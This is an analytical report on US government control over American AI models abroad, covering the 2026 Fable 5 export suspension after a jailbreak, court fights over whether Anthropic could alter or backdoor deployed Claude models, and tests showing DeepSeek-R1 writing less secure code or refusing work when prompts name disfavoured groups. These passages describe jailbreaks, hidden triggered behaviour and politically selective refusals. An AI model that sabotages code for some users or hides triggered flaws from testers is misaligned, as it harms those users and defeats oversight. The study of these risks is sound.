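Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share an underlying model, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity program. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

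Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to point out several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the use of a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them and issued the order as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who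 blamed the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. It later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* cites a report in The Times that some officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

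The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required the company, until further notice, to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations but gave no details of the danger. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, while its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

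| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| From July 1 | The public, worldwide, with a new filter | US organizations, with talks continuing about other partners |

### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

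Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice requiring one company to get a license for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect at once, without public comment. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Ordinary license applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

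The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents, but not people on temporary visas.

Suppose a Chicago software company employs a Canadian engineer on a work visa, and its coding tool sends every employee's requests to Fable 5 through one account. Anthropic can see the account but not who typed each request. If the engineer uses the tool, Anthropic may have made an unlicensed export to Canada. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, points out the same problem with autonomous agents and any other system that passes requests to a controlled model.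 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only way to comply immediately was to cut off everyone.

A ban on one country would be much easier to carry out, since Anthropic could treat customers there as it already treats those in China. If Commerce told Anthropic to close one foreign government's accounts, American customers would probably notice nothing. The worldwide shutdown is therefore a poor guide to how disruptive a narrower order would be.

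### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain a product. Lutnick used it to restrict people from every country, including US allies, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

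Both powers apply only to exports, and it is doubtful that using a hosted model is one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

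Commerce could answer that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign company can use the model's replies to train a copy of it (a practice called distillation). Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, for example, hacking tools. That might justify blocking those answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

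More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and whether other models had the same capability. Five days later, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

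The weakness of the legal case offers a dependent state limited reassurance, because Anthropic disagreed with the order and still obeyed it the same day. A foreign customer could have won in court months later and still have gone without the service until then.

### The terms of return

Commerce restored access in two steps. In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organizations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both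 models.

By then Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5 to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Like the existing classifiers, it sends blocked requests to another model, in this case the older Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Anthropic says the new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how many more.

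The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. It is also unclear how much the change improved safety. Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. If so, its customers lost some useful help and gained very little protection. Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing the risks. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

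Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power and staff for joint research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick's letter ending the controls also says the company will work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to require a license again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

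The duty to report malicious activity could lead Anthropic to report legitimate security work abroad to the US government, because a foreign agency testing its own network for weaknesses can look like an attacker. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, but it has not agreed to share ordinary requests with the government.

### Whether this counts as changing a model for users abroad

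A programmer in Lyon who asked for help with a bug on June 10 might have got an answer from Fable 5, while the same request in July might have gone to Opus 4.8. Anthropic made that change after the US government shut down the company's most important product, and the French government had no say in it.

Unlike a targeted change, this one affected Americans as much as foreigners, because the classifier screens requests by subject, not by the sender's country. Anthropic also announced the change, and users get a notice each time it affects them. The public passages of Lutnick's letters don't prescribe a particular filter, so Anthropic seems to have chosen the remedy and the government to have accepted it.

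Using the stricter classifier to target one country would take little engineering. Anthropic would have to run it only on accounts from that country and omit the notice. It had already planned to omit the notice for another set of Fable 5 safeguards. Officials in the affected country would then get somewhat worse answers to some technical questions, while the model of the same name worked normally everywhere else.

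The legal route to such a change is less obvious. A license requirement is a tool for stopping a service, and the June order did not tell Anthropic to give foreigners worse answers. But export licenses can come with conditions. If Commerce can require a license for access to a model, it might grant one for a particular country only if the provider limits what the model does there. The Anthropic settlement worked roughly this way without a formal license, since access returned after the company changed its product. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, raises the possibility that the administration could secretly demand control over what models say as a condition of release. It offers no evidence that this has happened.

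The partial return of Mythos 5 was the only stage that clearly favored Americans. For four days, US organizations on Lutnick's list had the model and foreign ones did not, and Anthropic was still negotiating about its international partners when Fable 5 returned. Foreign employees of the listed organizations could also use the model, so within two weeks Commerce had found a workable way to separate American institutions from foreign ones, which was to select users by employer instead of nationality.

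### Kill switch, security measure or misunderstanding

Many Europeans thought the order proved that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that it confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. *Dependence Day?*, by the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, treats the suspension as the moment when the threat became real. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe said it disproved the claim that the US government would never order a general disruption of digital services. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe described AI as critical infrastructure, like electricity.

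Commentators in India reacted similarly. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, stressed that businesses had lost a model overnight after building their work around it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models.

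Nick Reiners of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, considers these fears overblown. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), he calls the order a "kneejerk response" to the alleged jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. A government that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive options than forcing its most profitable companies to shut off their services.

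On the evening of the order, Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, but according to Politico, the treasury secretary had personally told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision. Rozenshtein mentions, without endorsing, the possibility that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, with which it was already fighting over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Personal hostility may have made officials less patient, but two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, so it was evidently worried about more than one company.

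The evidence mostly supports Reiners's account of the motive. No foreign government is known to have received a demand before, during or after the shutdown. The order cut off Americans along with everyone else, and it ended when Anthropic changed its safeguards and made its promises. The order coerced Anthropic, and foreign customers lost access as a side effect.

The critics are still right that Washington can cut foreign governments off. Whatever its motives, a ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost it that Friday evening, and the ministry's government had no warning and no means of appeal. Reiners's argument about self-destructive tools also depends on the shutdown being worldwide. Closing the accounts of one small state would cost American companies very little revenue, although other foreign customers might be alarmed if they heard about it.

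The leverage from such a cutoff also depends on the model. Anyone who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 the same day, probably with some loss of quality. Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic considers it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Axios reported that its removal had set back allies' cyber capabilities. A government seeking leverage would gain more by withholding specialized models like Mythos 5 than general ones with close substitutes.

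### The search for guarantees

Four days after the order, the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that these partners could be countries or companies, and that the scheme might offer a way around the restrictions. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington and said the technology should be available to all countries. By October, however, Reiners had written that US controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit.

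The European Union made its own approach to Washington after its companies and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the EU had to negotiate with the White House rather than Anthropic. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to secure the AI supply chain, and its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign the declaration. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he came home without even an informal one. European governments had something to offer because Washington wanted their help against China's hold on critical minerals, but they had already agreed to join the alliance.

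### US policy since June

The administration soon restricted another company's model without a formal order. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

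OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent is hard to call voluntary. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

The official basis for this cooperation is an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that the threat of export controls has created a licensing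 system anyway. The White House disputes this. When CNBC reported in July that the administration was dictating who could use the newest models, an official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to the reprint of *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, so foreign governments cannot read the rules. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A ministry planning to rent next year's best American model therefore could not know whether it would get the model at the same time as American customers, or at all.

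In November Commerce did publish a rule about foreign access, but it covers computing power, not the use of hosted models. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from getting around restrictions on advanced chips by renting them in third countries. Under the rule, which took effect on November 19, suppliers need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 processors.

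The same rule removed the only entry on Commerce's control list written for AI models. The Biden administration had created that entry, which covered model weights, in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Commerce has not published a general rule to replace it, but can still send another confidential letter to a single company, on the same contested legal theory it used in June.

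The rule could also make it harder for some countries to protect themselves by running models domestically. It added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers whose headquarters or parent company are in the United States. If the Indonesian government wants its own data center to run an open-weight model, its supplier may now need a US license to ship the chips, while an American cloud company building a data center in Indonesia could qualify for the exception.

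## Court records on whether a provider can alter a deployed model

In March 2026, three months before the export order, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told a federal court that Anthropic might shut off or alter the Claude models that American forces were using. Anthropic's executives swore that the company could do neither. The case produced some of the best public evidence of what a provider can do to a model after delivery, because each side had inside knowledge and a reason to contradict the other.

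### The contract dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed these customers some uses that its ordinary terms restrict, including offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

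That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

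The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3 under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its appeal brief. Anthropic challenged the designation under one of them, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in a California district court. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can review decisions made under it.

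### What the Pentagon claimed

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company could disable its technology or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed its red lines. He also feared that Claude would "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or back doors.

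In a March 17 declaration to the California court, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. He had little evidence that they intended to. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

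Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to a red line. If so, the company was asking for a say in military operations, but through the contract rather than through any technical control over the model.

A week later Michael filed a second declaration, which no longer mentioned interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers wrote in later briefs that real-time access to the model was "not DoW's true concern". They now warned of "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a version before delivering it.

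### Anthropic's sworn answer

Anthropic's chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, described in declarations how much control the company keeps over a deployed model. Once Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't change the model's answers. The company has no technical means of enforcing even its ban on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that in the D.C. case Anthropic also denied having a "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

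The declarations also contain an answer to Michael's point about drift. Using a delivered model does not change its weights. Ramasamy said that Anthropic cannot update Claude the way a company patches ordinary software, and must train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real uses and compare its behavior with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

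Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it could reach a deployed model. But the Pentagon had at least as strong an interest in proving that it could, and had its own security experts and control over the systems, yet offered no evidence. The Pentagon had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim to have found any. The Pentagon's retreat from its original accusation is more convincing than the declarations alone, although neither is an independent inspection.

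### Computers, updates and training

Anthropic could not interfere during an operation mainly because it did not run the computers. It had no way to replace the weights, add a system prompt or send a request to a different model. The declarations contain much less information about the contractors and cloud companies that did run the computers, and the government's case against Anthropic gave the judge no reason to examine whether those companies could alter the model.

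Whoever controls updates decides whether a developer's later decisions reach the customer. The Pentagon did not dispute that it decides when to put a new Claude model into service. It could keep using a version it had already tested, but that version would gradually fall behind competing models. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer that wants current models must therefore test each new one or trust the developer again.

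Any local copy is vulnerable to what the developer trained into it beforehand, because neither isolating the model nor controlling its updates removes that training. If a developer trained a model to give poor advice only about blockades, it would pass tests that never asked about them, and the flaw would remain after the model was moved to a network the developer could not reach. Researchers have trained models with hidden behavior of this general kind in laboratories.

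Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the government had given no evidence that its tests would miss a weakness planted by Anthropic. This lack of evidence was enough for a ruling against the government, but it does not show that the tests would find such a weakness. Lin wrote that many defense IT vendors could try to introduce unwanted functions through updates "without detection, if they wanted to". By the end of the case, the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

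### The California ruling

On August 27 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it publicly and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation violated section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as a law against covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she saw no reason to infer that it would resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way.

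She also found the government's behavior inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, according to press reports in the record. The Pentagon had also planned to keep Claude running for up to six months, which would be odd if it expected Anthropic to sabotage it during a war.

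All this is good evidence of what officials believed, but much weaker evidence of whether a provider can alter a deployed model, because the risk could be real even if officials were insincere about it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, had filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial AI vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. For Claude Gov, this control existed only in the contract, and the most Anthropic could do during an operation was complain or go to court. A commander might still hesitate to rely on a supplier that disputes the terms of use.

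### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit let the other designation stand in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the 2–1 majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had denied having a kill switch, and Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior through training in every new version.

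Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority thought Hegseth was entitled to a "clean break" instead of a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

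Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion because the word appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

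The judges disagreed about the law and the government's motives far more than about the technology. The D.C. majority read the law as covering the ordinary training of a model's next version, so it did not need to find that Anthropic could access a deployed model. By that standard every AI developer manipulates its product, since developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The ruling is therefore not evidence that Anthropic had planned or attempted a covert change. Foreign governments could use the same reasoning to exclude American models from their own ministries.

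The three D.C. judges had also shown early deference to the military in April, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing the supply of AI during an active conflict.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The full court had reversed rulings in favor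 of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling may not last either, since Axios reported that the government was likely to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### Why a foreign customer is in a weaker position

Anthropic's defense was that the Pentagon's arrangement kept the company out. Customers of an ordinary hosted model have almost none of that protection.

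| | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | Ordinary hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the computers | The Pentagon, its contractors or their cloud companies | The provider or its cloud company |
| Can the provider see requests? | No | Usually, subject to its privacy commitments |
| Can live safeguards change the response? | No | Yes |
| Who decides when to switch versions | The Pentagon, after testing | The provider, though customers can often choose among the versions on offer |
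| Can the provider cut off access? | Not to a model already delivered | Yes |

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The federal district court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A foreign health ministry could receive the same refusals and would also have to ask Anthropic for help, but it would have less influence over the company than the US government does.

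Anthropic has a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for one group of government customers. This is further evidence that a provider could give one government a worse model, although nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic has done so.

The Pentagon worried about a supplier acting on its own, but a foreign ministry also has to worry about the US government pressuring that supplier. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the terms on which Anthropic served the American military. The threat did not involve foreign customers, but it shows that a senior official was willing to consider legal compulsion when a provider refused a demand.

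Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and sued, which gives foreign customers some reassurance that it might also refuse to sabotage a foreign government's service. But the company estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's warning that the D.C. ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A provider facing that risk might be less willing to protect a foreign ministry with a small contract, particularly if the demand were secret and the ministry could not learn of it.

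A state with enough bargaining power could ask for an arrangement like the Pentagon's, with a tested copy of the model on computers the developer can't reach. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for classified work, but few foreign governments could vet an American company that way.

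## Field tests of whether released models treat some countries' users worse

A government that can't vet a provider can send its model the same request on behalf of different customers and compare the answers. In 2025 and 2026, three companies did this with Chinese models, asking them to write software for clients such as a Tibetan bank or an American federal agency. All three reported that some models wrote less secure code for people Beijing dislikes. The statistical evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest, and none of the companies showed that the difference was intentional.

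### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the best-known test. The American security company wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. It began each prompt with a short instruction telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, usually followed by a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike tried 121 versions and sent each combination of task and instruction five times, because a model's answers vary, for a total of 30,250 answers per model.

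The phrases were unrelated to the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code. Any phrase that did affect it would be a trigger, a feature of a request that switches a model into different behavior. A second language model graded every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

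When nothing was added to the request, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable, close to the 16% for a Western open-weight model. When the request described the customer as "an industrial control system based in Tibet", 27.2% had severe flaws. For a Tibetan financial institution, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment software that stored passwords in the code, but described the result as following PayPal's best practices. For a Uyghur community group, it built a website that let anyone open the administrator's page. The same request for a football fan club produced much less serious flaws.

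The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning, the text a model generates before its answer, often contained a full plan for the program, but the answer was then a one-line apology.

CrowdStrike itself ran the downloaded weights of DeepSeek-R1, so the refusals and flaws came from the weights and not from anything DeepSeek did to particular customers' requests.

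### How strong the Tibet result is

Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). For the Tibetan control system, 27.2% means 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at baseline. The usual test divides the gap between the two shares by the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 2.2

Here 0.231 is the average of the two shares and 0.769 is one minus that average. If the phrase had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

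But CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline. If none of the phrases had any effect, about six comparisons would still be significant at the 0.05 threshold, and about three of those would show worse code. A common correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons. To meet the lower threshold, a version would have needed flaws in about 33% of its answers. The comparisons also share one baseline, so if its 250 answers happened to be unusually secure, many phrases would look harmful.

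The calculation treats the 250 answers as independent, although they include five attempts at each task. CrowdStrike's report does not break the results down by task, so the evidence could be stronger or weaker than the calculation suggests. If the 20 or so extra flaws were spread evenly over the tasks, comparing results task by task would remove differences in difficulty and give a p-value below 0.03. But the same 20 flaws could come from four tasks that went from secure to flawed in all five attempts. Four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way.

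The baseline is also a poor match, because the Tibetan version mentions both a place and an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports earlier CrowdStrike figures, first published by *The Washington Post*, showing that 22.8% of the code for industrial control systems had flaws when the request named no region. The rate for the Tibetan version was only 4.4 percentage points higher. If the 22.8% also comes from 250 answers, a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

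The same figures show a stronger result for the Islamic State: when that group was to run the control system, 42.1% of the answers were unsafe. The model refused 61% of requests for the group, which would leave about 98 answers to grade, but the gap from 22.8% still gives a z of about 3.6, which is significant after correcting for 120 comparisons. However, the Islamic State is also an enemy of Western governments, and Western models refuse to help it too. The result therefore suggests that DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for groups that its training text describes as evil, which would not require a Chinese policy.

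CrowdStrike may have better evidence than the figure it publicized. It says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong produced significantly less secure code. The published list of phrases fits a design in which each place or group appeared in 12 versions, or 3,000 answers. With 3,000 answers on each side of a comparison, a gap of about 2 percentage points would be statistically significant. But CrowdStrike did not publish the combined rate for each place or group. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking and assumed that the results for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan customers were less striking.

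### An unsuccessful replication

Kroiz and Singh, two researchers in an AI safety training program, tried to reproduce the effect and could not. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes their smaller version of CrowdStrike's test, which used two of its prominent triggers and a control, with 20 tasks and five attempts at each. As in the original, a language model graded the code from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control, even when they switched the grading to a yes-or-no question about each flaw.

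However, with 100 answers for each phrase, they would probably have missed an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported. The table shows how often a test of each size would detect a real rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance threshold, if the answers were independent.

| Test | Answers per phrase | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Kroiz and Singh, 20 tasks | 100 | 28% |
| CrowdStrike, 50 tasks | 250 | 59% |
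| Kroiz and Singh, CyberSecEval | 282 | 64% |
| Size needed for the usual 80% standard | About 410 | 80% |

CrowdStrike's test was too small to reliably detect such an effect in any single version. Statistically significant results from small tests tend to exaggerate the effect, so the true gap for the Tibetan control system is probably below 8 points.

The third row shows a second experiment by Kroiz and Singh, who tested the same triggers on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of coding problems developed by Meta and CrowdStrike. A program that scans code for known flaws graded the answers instead of a language model. They again found no noticeable difference. This is better evidence against the effect, although such scanners miss some kinds of flaws that a language model might catch.

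The 20-task test also left little room for a trigger to make the answers worse, because about 85% of them counted as vulnerable even without one. A trigger that multiplied the odds of a flaw by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's Tibetan example would raise that share to only about 90%, and a test with 100 answers per phrase would detect the increase less than a fifth of the time.

Commenters first suspected the grader was too strict. One then read the model's answers and concluded that the code really was that bad. Many of the tasks had an obvious insecure solution, such as inserting a user's text directly into a database command, and any score of 3 or more counted as vulnerable. Other tests designed to provoke flaws also give poor results. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on 200 tasks given to four leading American models. Between 83% and 95%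 of the answers worked, but only 24–36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to test.

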